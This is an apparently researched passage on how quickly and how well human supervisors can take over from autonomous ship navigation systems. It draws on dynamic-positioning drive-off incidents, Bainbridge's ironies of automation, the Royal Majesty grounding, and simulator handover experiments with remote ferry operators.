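The survey is weak evidence for exact values. The respondents were volunteers relying on memory, and only 37 answered every question. Someone hurrying to the bridge is not looking at a clock and may later underestimate how long it took. The times also include the journey to the bridge, which a seated remote operator does not have to make. They are most useful as a warning that an on-call person needs minutes, and that some people need several times the average.

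### Drive-offs in dynamic positioning

Offshore oil loading provides evidence from real emergencies. In dynamic positioning, a computer uses a vessel's thrusters to hold it in place without anchors, while an operator monitors the system and can take control. Shuttle tankers use it while loading oil through a hose from a floating production vessel. In the North Sea and off Canada, the two vessels are usually 70 to 80 metres apart, and loading takes about 20 hours.

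The operator's worst problem is a drive-off, in which a fault makes the thrusters push the tanker out of position, here towards the production vessel. In *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?*, Captain Fiander describes how the operator has to diagnose it. The first sign may look normal, because the tanker always moves a little. If the display shows full thrust, the operator has to check a second display, because the sensor could be wrong. The operator then has to work out the tanker's speed and direction, the distance left and what the alarms mean. One simulated drive-off set off 12 alarms in the 2 minutes and 44 seconds before the collision.

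Fiander reproduces times from five real incidents, taken from Vinnem and Liyanage's *Human-Technical Interface of Collision Risk Under Dynamic Conditions* (2008). The last column below is derived from the others.

| Initial distance | Operator acted after | Collision after | Time left when the operator acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 100 s | 120 s | 20 s |
| 70 m | 80 s | 140 s | 60 s |
| 80 m | 50 s | 130 s | 80 s |
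| 75 m | 30 s | No collision | |
| 70 m | Probably 40 s | No collision | |

In the third incident, the operator acted 80 seconds before the collision and still could not prevent it. To work, the manoeuvre the operator chose would have had to start earlier than that. A designer who counted the whole 130 seconds as time available would have thought this operator had plenty of time.

Fiander concludes that operators generally have to react within 30 to 45 seconds to avoid a collision, or within 60 seconds to end up with a near miss. In simulated drive-offs, the first alarms came after 9 to 12 seconds, so an operator who waits for an alarm has only about 18 to 36 seconds left to avoid a collision. The low end of that range is close to the 20-second lower limit from the inland experiments. The dynamic positioning operator, moreover, is supposed to have been continuously watching a single vessel.

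Five incidents are too few to establish a precise limit. Even if reaction time made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two operators who avoided a collision were also the two fastest. The tankers, faults and manoeuvres also differed, and successful recoveries may be missing from the records. *Report on UKCS DP shuttle tanker incidents 1998*, by the British safety regulator HSE, found clear under-reporting of near misses. It also found that collisions between shuttle tankers and floating production or storage vessels had become 74% less frequent over the period it studied. But *On the need for online decision support in FPSO-shuttle tanker collision risk* (2015) reports statistics from 2013 showing that the frequency of operational accidents over the previous ten years was about ten times the target.

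#### Why the limit moves

The last moment when the operator can act effectively depends on the manoeuvre. Early in a drive-off, the operator may be able to stop the tanker. Later, they may have to turn the bow away while slowing down. Later still, it can be better to leave the failed propeller running and steer past the production vessel. An operator who takes longer to understand the situation therefore has to attempt a harder manoeuvre.

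Fiander tried the last option in a simulator. He waited until the tanker was 45 metres from the production vessel, 106 seconds after the drive-off began, and got past by using full rudder and full thrust first one way and then the other. He calls the result a near miss. When he repeated the run without acting, the tanker collided with the vessel after 160 seconds. His late success does not contradict the limit of 30 to 45 seconds, because he knew beforehand what would fail, when he would act and what he would do, so he needed no time to notice, understand or decide. He thinks a real operator who responded that late would probably have collided.

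Greater separation gives the operator more time, but not in proportion to the distance. Off Brazil, the vessels may be up to 150 metres apart. A tanker in a drive-off starts almost from rest and speeds up, so if its acceleration is constant, doubling the distance increases the time to collision by only about 41%. The same factor applies to the latest moment for stopping, so a limit of 45 seconds at 75 metres would become about 64 seconds at 150 metres. The extra 19 seconds would still have been useful to the operator in the third incident, who missed the 45-second limit by only five seconds.

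#### Speed and accuracy

Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation in the Design*, describe similar time limits across the offshore industry. During supply or lifting work, a movement of a few metres can be too much, and the operator may have only a few seconds. At distances of 40 to 100 metres, the operator often has 30 to 60 seconds to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it.

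The researchers start from a 1% chance of error and multiply it for conditions that make errors more likely. For time pressure in dynamic positioning, they would usually multiply by 10 or 50, which raises the chance of error to 10% or 50%. If the vessel is already moving too fast to stop, they treat failure as certain. The multipliers come from a general method for the oil and gas industry and the researchers' own assessment, which drew on manuals, simulator observations and interviews with four experienced people. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but it is reasonable to assume that people with just enough time will make more mistakes than people with plenty.

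Hogenboom and colleagues also describe the operator's dilemma. Waiting gives the operator more information, but by the time there is enough for a decision, it may be too late to intervene. Two of Fiander's cases show opposite errors. In one, a power failure left a tanker's positioning system with a single working propeller, which was not enough to hold position, but the system kept trying. The master took control only 37 metres from the production vessel, and the tanker hit it. The incident lasted 4 minutes and 50 seconds, so waiting too long was a bigger problem than a lack of time.

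In the other case, a vessel working near a platform lost one of its two stern thrusters but was still holding its position. The operator had no urgent reason to act, yet switched to manual control and could not hold the vessel in place, and it touched the platform. An industry review concluded that the vessel could have moved away safely if the operator had left the automatic system on. A study of takeovers that records only how quickly people touch the controls would miss harmful early actions like this one, so the time needed has to be measured until the operator gives an effective order.

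Practice seems to help with this. In *The Use of Simulators for the Emergency Response Training of Dynamic Positioning* (2025), nine operators at a laboratory in Japan each worked through four emergency tasks near marine structures, with a checklist to help them decide. Their ship-handling experience and previous training influenced how well they did. This is compatible with the survey of masters, which found no relation between experience and estimated speed, because a person can choose better without arriving sooner. However, the group was small, and all of the operators came to the laboratory expecting emergencies.

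A remote operator on a coastal route would usually have more time than these tanker operators, because ships in open water are miles apart. But the tanker operators' task is easier in other ways. They sit at the controls of one vessel, the thing they might hit is always in the same direction, and they know in advance that a drive-off is the main danger.

### How early the alert must come

Designers can also use the time needed to calculate how far away the other ship must be when the alert comes. This distance is the closing speed multiplied by the time needed, plus the distance at which the last effective manoeuvre must begin. For the two ships meeting head-on, the published times give the following minimum distances, without any margin.

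| Person who has to act | Time needed | Basis | Alert distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator overseeing the ship | 10 seconds | Judgement, Fjørtoft and Rødseth | 1.1 miles |
| Person at the controls, simple situation | 20 seconds | Experiments by Shyshova and colleagues | 1.2 miles |
| Operator busy with other work | 2 minutes | Judgement, Fjørtoft and Rødseth | 2 miles |
| Master on call, average | 2.9 minutes | Survey, Wróbel and colleagues | 2.5 miles |
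| Master on call, slowest | 10 minutes | Survey, Wróbel and colleagues | 6 miles |
| Sleeping crew | 20 minutes | Judgement, Rødseth and Wennersberg | 11 miles |

Early alerts can produce many false alarms. Eleven miles before two ships meet, either may still have a planned turn ahead of it, and most meetings will resolve themselves. If only one in 20 such alerts concerned a real problem, the master would get up needlessly 19 times for every real problem. A tired master could easily stop trusting such a system, as the captain of the *John S. McCain* stopped trusting his ship's steering controls.

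A call in two stages would reduce the burden. The system could first call the master to the bridge, then request a decision only if the other ship had not turned by the time it was, say, three miles away. The master would still get up unnecessarily on some nights, but would have the rest of the approach to follow the traffic. The system could also describe the situation by voice while the master was on the way, as an officer might.

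The ship can also gain time by slowing down. If the autonomous ship in the example dropped from 15 knots to 5 at the two-mile alert, the closing speed would fall from 30 knots to 20, and the usable mile would last three minutes instead of two. That would be just enough for the average on-call master if the ship slowed instantly. But a ship loses speed gradually, so the gain would be smaller and the master would probably still be too late. Fjørtoft and Rødseth also ask how the automation could take a first action when the response time is too long for the deadline.

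None of these measures helps when the sensors detect a hazard late. Suppose a ship doing 15 knots picks up a drifting wooden boat on radar at 0.8 nautical miles and has to begin its turn at half a mile, which leaves 72 seconds. A master on call cannot help in that time, so either someone must already be at the controls or the ship must be able to avoid the boat alone.

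## Regaining awareness after long monitoring

An operator can answer an alert within seconds and still need minutes to understand the traffic. During those minutes, the operator lacks situation awareness, which Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

### Three levels of awareness in one encounter

Suppose an officer on watch at night sees a red light four miles away, off the starboard bow. It is a ferry's port sidelight, and its compass bearing does not change over the next three minutes. Perception means noticing the light, its bearing and its distance. Understanding means knowing that a steady bearing and a shrinking distance indicate a collision course, and that the officer's ship must give way because the ferry is to starboard. Projection means working out that the ships will meet in about twelve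 minutes, that the ferry will probably keep its course, and that a turn to starboard will pass behind it but close to a fishing boat.

When the machine does the work, the supervisor gradually perceives less because none of their decisions depend on looking. An officer navigating the ship checks the bearing to make a decision, but a supervisor can skip that check on most days without consequence.

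A supervisor's understanding of the situation fades during long monitoring because it comes partly from making decisions. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that people who control a process remember the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, not the raw readings. An officer who ruled out a turn to port ten minutes ago because of a shoal still knows about the shoal, but a supervisor who made no such decision may never have noticed it.

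Projection depends on perception and comprehension, so it gets worse when either does. The supervisor has to predict what both the machine and the ferry will do.

In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues used a simulator experiment with 16 students to measure how an autopilot affects each level of situation awareness. Each student took a 75-metre coastal ship along two routes in a Danish fjord, steering by joystick on one and using an autopilot on the other. Three times on each route, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the view and asked two questions per level, whose answers they could check against the true situation. Half of the students also had a heavier load of side tasks, such as remembering a four-digit number for a minute.

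Both the autopilot and the heavier workload reduced students' awareness. The two effects added up, so the autopilot did not make up for the extra work. The autopilot most clearly affected projection, the ability to predict what will happen next, while overall scores for perception and understanding did not fall significantly. Students on autopilot were worse at reporting how many ships were close by but better at naming buildings on the shore. They were apparently still looking out of the window, but at things that mattered less for navigation.

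At the recommended speeds, each route took the students only about 23 minutes, so awareness can suffer early in a four-hour watch. But the students were not professional officers, and the projection questions were about the distance to the next waypoint and the next change of course, both of which people must know when steering by hand but can ignore on autopilot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people lose track of what they do not need, but weaker evidence that they get worse at predicting other ships.

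### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied process plants and aircraft cockpits. Her argument applies to any system that relies on a person to take over when automation fails:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The operator then has two jobs, which are to monitor the automation and to take over when it cannot cope.
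3. Manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how far to move a control and when. Knowledge that people rarely use also becomes harder to recall.
4. An operator who is not in control has no detailed picture of the current situation, and building one takes time.
5. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.
6. When the operator does have to take over, something is probably wrong, so the task needs more skill than usual.

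Automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control could do well. This problem grows as automation improves, because the operator gets less practice, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

An officer who makes ten avoiding manoeuvres a day for 200 days a year makes 2,000 a year. If a navigation system handles 99 in every 100, the operator handles only 20 a year, which are likely to be the hardest.

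Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. A poor helmsman makes a ship's heading swing in the same way. But those studies compare different people, so they don't show that an experienced person loses the skill, and she gives no figures for how quickly that happens.

Bainbridge reports that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for the process. The masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues thought they needed about three minutes to build a picture of the situation in an emergency, including the trip to the bridge. Traffic may be quicker to grasp than a chemical plant. The masters may also have been acting on very little information, which Bainbridge thinks is all anyone can do in a hurry.

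She recommends an automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to any failure that develops within seconds. Fallback states on ships follow the same reasoning. She objects to leaving people the remaining tasks without considering whether they can do them, not to automation itself.

### Boredom, over-trust, lost skill and lost ship sense

Four different problems can leave a supervisor unable to recover a situation, and they call for different remedies.

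| Problem | What goes wrong | When it develops | Does an alert help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | The operator stops looking | Within a single watch | Usually, because it brings attention back |
| Over-trust | The operator looks, but believes the machine over other evidence | After a long period of reliable service | Only if something detects the machine's error |
| Skill loss | The operator knows what to do but does it badly | Probably over months or years | No |
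| Loss of ship sense | The operator cannot feel or hear the ship | As soon as the operator moves ashore | Partly, if it supplies the missing information |

Requiring an operator to keep a log is a traditional remedy for boredom, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

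Ship sense is the feel for a ship that officers get from its motion, sounds and response to the controls, as well as from what they see. An officer who feels the ship start slamming into the waves can slow down before any instrument shows a problem. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) argue in *From desk to field* that an operator ashore loses most of these cues and has to rebuild the situation from several screens. Even an attentive, well-practised operator has this problem.

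Lack of skill may be a bigger problem in later generations of operators. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual control, which their successors will not have. Similarly, a remote operator who was once a ship's officer can lose ship-handling skill, but one who has never worked at sea may never have learned it.

### The *Royal Majesty*, 10 June 1995

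The *Royal Majesty*, a three-year-old cruise ship, was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. According to The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding*, the grounding appears to have begun with a loose wire in the receiver's antenna.

Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading without measuring drift. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official report, describes how little warning this design gave. The receiver chirped like a wristwatch for one second in total, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about nine centimetres wide. The officers knew what these letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen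 them. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot kept using them.

The ship drifted off its track while the radar's map overlay showed it on course. There were several opportunities to notice the drift over the last three hours.

| Time | Clue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | A radar target passes where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should be, but the sun's glare hides it | The chief officer assumes that it is the buoy |
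| About 20:30 | A lookout reports a yellow light to port | The second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| Shortly after | Both lookouts report high red lights to port | The same |
| 20:42 | A fishing vessel radios a cruise ship that it has seen in an unusual place | No confirmed answer from the ship |
| About 21:45 | The second officer has not seen the next buoy | He tells the master that he has |
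| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship veers and heels over | The second officer switches to manual steering, and the master runs to the bridge |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground 17 miles from where its officers believed it was | |

The red lights were probably those of radio towers on Nantucket, which ships generally cannot see from the traffic lanes about 30 miles away. The second officer had reduced the range of the radar in use to six miles. When the master reached the bridge, he set a second radar to 12 miles and saw the island less than 10 miles away. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

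No handover took place because no part of the system prompted one. There was enough time for one, since almost two hours passed between the yellow light and the grounding. Skill loss is an unlikely explanation, because the master had been at sea for 32 years and the ship carried Loran-C, an independent radio positioning system that still showed the correct position. Tiredness is not an obvious explanation either, as the second officer had slept for about seven hours and taken a two-hour nap before his watch.

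Over-trust explains the case best. The second officer said he had reported the buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The officers also plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used the same receiver that was giving the autopilot wrong positions. Like Bainbridge's log, the hourly plotting kept them busy without checking anything.

The chief officer testified to comparing the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the outcome, because the error would have had to grow from one mile at 18:00 to at least 15 miles at 22:25, a drift of more than three knots.

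The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's poor training, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. The design was the easiest of these to fix. Software that compared the two positioning systems could have raised an alarm hours earlier.

The master was at his desk when he finally noticed something was wrong. He felt the ship heel and ran to the bridge. An operator ashore would not have felt the heel.

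### Trials with remote operators

Man and colleagues ran their trials for MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed bulk carriers. Four master mariners and a ship's engineer spent two days in a prototype control centre, taking turns as operator, captain and engineer. The operator watched six simulated ships, each with a dashboard of nine panels marked by green, yellow or red flags. The five scenarios were two engine faults, heavy weather, a ship that ignored the collision regulations (COLREG), and a precise manoeuvre through a channel to hand the ship to a boarding crew.

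One operator missed an alarm because he was concentrating on other tasks, and participants thought they would probably miss silent alarms. Some alarms came too late because the designers had set the thresholds badly. Participants wanted camera pictures and sound from the ship to check what the screens showed.

Calls for help also depended on the operator's confidence. In an engine failure, the operator soon asked for the engineer because he knew he lacked the expertise. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could manage alone and later admitted he had called the captain late. The captain then had to make the final decision without having followed any of the events leading up to it.

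These trials are useful for finding problems, but they cannot show how common the problems are. Only five people took part, they had about two hours of preparation, and parts of the software did not work properly. The evidence comes from observation and interviews, and awareness was not scored.

Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, built a second prototype on a complete ship's bridge system and tested it with six participants. This time they measured performance objectively and also asked participants to rate their own awareness. They again found slow decisions and a loss of ship sense, along with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. The bridge system used established technology, so an unfinished prototype probably doesn't fully explain the problems. Six participants is still a very small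 sample, and self-ratings are a doubtful measure of awareness because people don't know when they have missed a ship.

*Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, by Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues, describes a Japanese experiment in which the emergency was a failure of the operator's own equipment. Three people supervised a simulated 16.5-metre vessel as it steered itself between waypoints. The screen showing the view ahead then failed, and the researchers froze the scenario to ask what the operator had been paying attention to and planned to do. The operator then had to steer by joystick towards the route until the view returned. Later the system failed again, and the researchers held a second interview.

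An eye tracker recorded where the operators looked. Two of them spent between 72% and 92% of the time looking at the forward view, so they depended heavily on the screen that failed. The third divided attention almost equally between the view, the chart and the ship's data in the first part of the run. After the first failure, all three looked at the chart more often, and its share of their attention rose from 34% to 52%, from 3% to 12% and from 15% to 22%. A single failure seems to have taught them to keep track of their position in another way, which supports letting operators experience failures in training.

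Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues (2023) report in *Analysis of the Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operators in an Emergency* that the operators' answers matched their behaviour and gaze. Unlike Müller-Plath and colleagues, they asked about thoughts and plans and did not score answers as right or wrong, so the experiment shows which information operators used but not how accurately they understood the situation. Only one of the three operators had a maritime officer's licence.

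### A display for the first few seconds

Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, proposes a screen that brings an operator up to date after an alert. In his example, an icon shows a ship approaching on the port bow, as it would look from the bridge. A shrinking pie chart counts down to the moment the automation will manoeuvre by itself. The screen also shows the weather, the relevant COLREG rule, the recommended action and alternatives the operator can select with a click.

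The SEAMLESS project that Krogness describes does the opposite of Porathe's approach, showing few details in normal operation and a full picture after an alert. Porathe's approach seems better for the first few seconds, because searching a full picture takes time. The operator should still be able to open the full picture immediately, since a short summary might leave out a fishing boat that makes the recommended turn dangerous.

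The countdown is probably the most useful part, because it shows how long the operator has to think and what will happen if nobody responds. But the display is accurate only if the automation has interpreted the situation correctly, and Porathe acknowledges that it will sometimes misinterpret it. On the *Royal Majesty*, a display like this would have stayed blank or shown the ship on its track.

Porathe's paper presents a concept and reports no measurements, so there is no evidence yet that the screen improves performance or even that operators prefer it. A suitable test would compare how long operators take to give an effective order with and without the screen, and would include some cases in which the screen's summary is wrong.

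### Showing what the system is doing and why

Designers can also let the supervisor follow the machine's reasoning, which researchers call transparency. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, divides the information into layers on a radar screen. The basic layer shows the system's decision, such as a 12-degree turn to starboard to give way, and the planned track for the next 18 minutes. Another layer shows the analysis behind the decision. It marks the most dangerous ship in red and other relevant ships in orange, and shows the directions in which the autonomous ship can safely turn. The last layer adds the input data, including every detected ship and the state of the sensors.

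The researchers put the decision first because a supervisor probably wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision before asking how it reached its answer. This order also suits someone who has just been called to the screen.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports the strongest test of any remedy here. In this controlled experiment, 34 navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, half simple and half complex, with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. It also helped navigators understand the system's reasoning in both simple and complex traffic. But when the display included that reasoning, they took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned to do.

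The navigators' measured awareness improved, not just their opinions. This does not show that they would recover a dangerous situation more often, because their task was to interpret what the system displayed. The test scenarios also left out bad weather and technical failures, and each conflict involved only one other ship. The researchers advise caution in time-critical uses. The extra reading time is worth it when the operator has ten minutes, but with 60 seconds, the operator may be better off seeing only the planned manoeuvre and the main danger.

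In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested transparency layers on nautical students and licensed navigators, measuring their awareness and satisfaction. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. A company that chose its displays based on what operators prefer could therefore end up with operators who are satisfied but intervene too little.

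*When Transparency Fails* reports a test of a much simpler kind of transparency, a single figure for how confident a decision aid was in its advice. People who followed the aid passed other ships at safer distances, but showing the confidence figure did not make people follow the aid more often or manoeuvre more safely. This is one of the few studies here to measure the safety of the manoeuvre itself. However, a confidence figure does not explain the advice, so the result is weak evidence against the richer layers.

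Transparency also has limits, and better graphics cannot remove all of them. In a talk on this research, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, van de Merwe (2023) listed three: important information can get lost among everything else on the screen, information about the system's reasoning may not be integrated, and understanding the system has little effect if the operator cannot control it.

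The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes software that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much to explain, which could reduce overload. But Bainbridge objected to a similar idea in 1983 because nobody knew how confused operators would be by displays that changed without their control. An operator who is already unsure what the ship is doing should not also have to work out why the screen looks different.

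### Cameras and wide screens

The operators in the MUNIN trials wanted to see and hear the ship, and those in the Japanese experiment relied mainly on the forward view. Gusev and colleagues at the Norwegian university NTNU have built a workstation around this preference. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes how the workstation developed over seven rounds of design, from a single screen in a van to a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic picture, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. The team tested it with *milliAmpere1*, the small research vessel that Christensen and colleagues also used.

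According to the Ocean Autonomy Cluster, an industry group, the new features substantially improved situation awareness, reduced mental load and made operation more efficient. The team used operator feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements, but the group reports no figures or comparison conditions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was in performance and how much in the operators' opinions.

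The design suits direct remote control, where the operator is already watching the picture. It helps less when someone is called to the screen after two quiet hours and still has to work out which of the visible boats matter. A panoramic picture also would not have helped the operators in the Japanese experiment when their view failed, because they needed the chart, which two of them had barely looked at before.

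Sound and vibration can replace part of ship sense, but only for conditions that the sensors detect and the link transmits. A five-metre ferry in sheltered water is also a poor test of whether an operator could feel a loaded cargo ship slamming or responding slowly to its rudder.

### Regular manual practice

Displays do not restore lost skill. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, giving them simulator practice. Fifteen minutes a shift would add up to 50 hours over a year of 200 shifts. On a ship, this manual practice would mostly be easy steering in open water, because a company would not want someone to practise in a crowded strait. It would keep the operator familiar with the controls but would not prepare them for emergencies.

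Bainbridge thinks a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Neither kind can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

Practice on a real ship also carries a risk that may have been smaller in her plants. Each session requires two transfers of control, one to the operator and one back, and the *John S. McCain* collision began with a routine transfer. Sessions should therefore take place far from other traffic, with the navigation system ready to take control back.

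Designers can reduce the need for practice by giving operators less to do by hand. Porathe doubts that remote operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skills could control a ship completely by hand. He suggests letting them order a heading and speed, or drag a waypoint on the chart, while the automation works the rudder and engine. The Japanese experiment supports this, since its researchers concluded that a joystick was probably difficult to use with so little physical feedback. But such orders depend on the automation, so someone needs to be able to steer directly if it fails.

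The evidence for regular practice at sea is indirect. In the dynamic positioning study of nine operators, earlier training influenced how well they handled emergencies, but nobody compared people who practised every shift with people who only watched. A company with a remote operations centre could run that comparison by having half its operators steer for 15 minutes a shift over six months while the others only monitored. It could then give both groups the same unexpected emergency in a simulator and record how many in each group gave an effective order in time.

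## Simulator experiments on sudden handovers

In most experiments on situation awareness, researchers either freeze the simulation to ask questions or ask navigators what a display means. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether someone who had only been watching could step in and save the vessel. The 32 participants supervised simulated autonomous ferries, and each had to intervene twice, first in a handover that the automation started and then in a takeover, where they had to detect the event themselves.

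The researchers varied five conditions, each with two levels, and assigned the combinations at random, so they could use the same sessions to estimate the effect of every condition.

| Condition | Levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group outperformed the other |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but had only minor effects on performance |
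| Ferries supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time window | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Available or unavailable | Worse without it |

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, used collision data from this programme to estimate probabilities of human error. The two papers almost certainly describe the same people, since both had 32 participants and the same five conditions, they share four authors, and Cheng and colleagues state that their data come from the larger experiment. Any accident of sampling would therefore affect both papers, so agreement between them is not a replication.

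### A ferry between two boats

The simulated vessel was a copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Participants had a map of the whole canal, a close-up of each ferry and a main view for steering. They used a joystick and a panel with a button for switching to manual control. Sixteen participants were licensed navigators, 11 of them with the highest class of certificate, and the other 16 regularly played computer games.

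Each collision test began with the ferry crossing back and forth by itself at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop, as designed, to let it pass. But stopping is not always a safe fallback, and in these tests it put the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The automation could avoid only one boat, so the second would hit the ferry unless the participant intervened.

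In half the conditions, a message asked the participant to take over. Without it, the participant had to notice the second boat unaided. Cheng and colleagues call this message a pre-warning, and it appears to be what Veitch and colleagues call decision support. Veitch and colleagues varied this support separately from the type of intervention, so the message did not determine whether an intervention was a handover or a takeover.

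The researchers set the time window by changing where the second boat started. At 5 knots a boat covers about 2.6 metres a second, so it started roughly 51 metres from the collision point for the 20-second window and 154 metres away for the 60-second window. Each window ended at the collision, so participants had to start an effective manoeuvre before then. The ferry would take more than five seconds to travel its own length at 3 knots, and longer here because it had just stopped. In the 20-second window, participants probably had less than 15 seconds to notice the boat, understand the danger and act.

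### From tasks to measurements

Cheng and colleagues began with a task analysis. They drew the possible sequences of events, from a boat on a collision course to a safe passage, a near miss or a collision. They then broke the operator's part into seven basic tasks:

1. Keep watching the screens.
2. Detect the danger.
3. See or hear the alarm.
4. Press the button to take over.
5. Assess the risk of collision.
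6. Choose a strategy.
7. Steer with the joystick.

Each task has a corresponding error, but the experiment left out the errors for the first and third tasks because the researchers told participants to keep watching and made sure they could see and hear the request. This makes it easier to study what happens after the alert, but it removes two of the most plausible failures in a real control centre. In the MUNIN trials, for example, an operator missed an alarm while helping another ship, which could not have happened in this experiment.

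The researchers measured the remaining errors as follows:

- **Detection:** whether participants said in an interview that they had noticed the danger.
- **Takeover time:** the time from the second boat leaving its berth until the participant pressed the button. A takeover was timely if it came before the collision.
- **Takeover quality:** adequate if both boats were more than 15.4 metres away at that moment, which is the combined length of the ferry and one boat.
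- **Strategy:** whether participants said they had a plan for avoiding the collision and followed it.
- **Situation under manual control:** good if the ferry stayed more than 15.4 metres from both boats, moderate if it came closer to one of them and bad if it came closer to both.

A takeover counted as timely even if the participant pressed the button one second before the collision, which could be too late to help. The quality measure corrects for this, because the second boat takes about six seconds to cover 15.4 metres. However, it could also penalise a participant who took over promptly while the first boat was passing close by.

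### The network and one probability worked through

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Cheng and colleagues tested whether each of their five conditions affected each of their five measures, and drew an arrow where the result was statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the condition had no effect.

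They drew ten of 25 possible arrows. If none of the conditions mattered, chance alone would produce about one, so most of the arrows probably reflect real effects. The time window (p < 0.0001), the pre-warning (p = 0.0072) and task complexity (p = 0.0353) each had a significant effect on takeover time. Monitoring time had no significant effect on takeover time, and background had no significant effect on any measure.

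"Task complexity" combines the number of ferries and the amount of traffic. In the simple condition, a participant supervised one ferry among fewer than ten boats. In the complex condition, there were three ferries and 15 boats. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra ferries from that of the heavier traffic.

With 60 seconds, every participant took over before the collision. The table gives the share who failed to do so with 20 seconds.

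| 20-second window | With pre-warning | Without pre-warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 0% | 25% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | 25% | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues report a 31% probability of takeover failure in the complex condition. The calculation takes three steps:

1. With 20 seconds, the probability of failure is 25% with the pre-warning and 100% without it. The network treats the two cases as equally likely, so the average is 62.5%.
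2. With 60 seconds, the probability is 0% in both cases.
3. The network also treats the two time windows as equally likely, so the overall probability is half of 62.5%, or about 31%.

The same calculation for one ferry in light traffic gives about 6%.

The 31% depends on the assumption that half of all emergencies leave only 20 seconds. The researchers chose that proportion to make the experiment efficient, not to estimate how often such emergencies occur. If only one emergency in ten left 20 seconds, the probability in the complex condition would be about 6%. A company using the network in a risk assessment would have to replace these proportions with its own.

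#### The ranking

Cheng and colleagues rank the time window as the strongest influence on takeover failure, followed by task complexity and then the pre-warning. The time window clearly belongs first, since every failure occurred with the 20-second window. They conclude that operators most likely need more than 20 seconds to recover situation awareness, which is consistent with the takeover times from inland vessels.

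In the table, adding ferries and traffic raises the probability of failure by exactly as much as removing the pre-warning, but the pre-warning ranks higher in the significance tests. The ranking of these two factors therefore gives designers little basis for choosing between a better warning system and fewer ships per operator.

One difficulty alone led to failure in a quarter of cases, while both together led to failure every time. A pre-warning may help most when an operator is watching several ferries, because it shows which one needs attention.

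The probability of an adequate takeover rose from 20% with 20 seconds to 69% with 60 seconds. Even with 60 seconds, therefore, at least one boat was too close by the researchers' standard in almost a third of takeovers.

#### After the takeover

A collision was still possible after a participant pressed the button. Under manual control, the network's probabilities are 12% for adequate performance, 75% for inadequate performance and 13% for failure, which meant a collision. Adequate performance required both a strategy and more than 15.4 metres of clearance from both boats. This is a demanding standard in a narrow canal, so the 12% does not mean that most participants handled the ferry dangerously.

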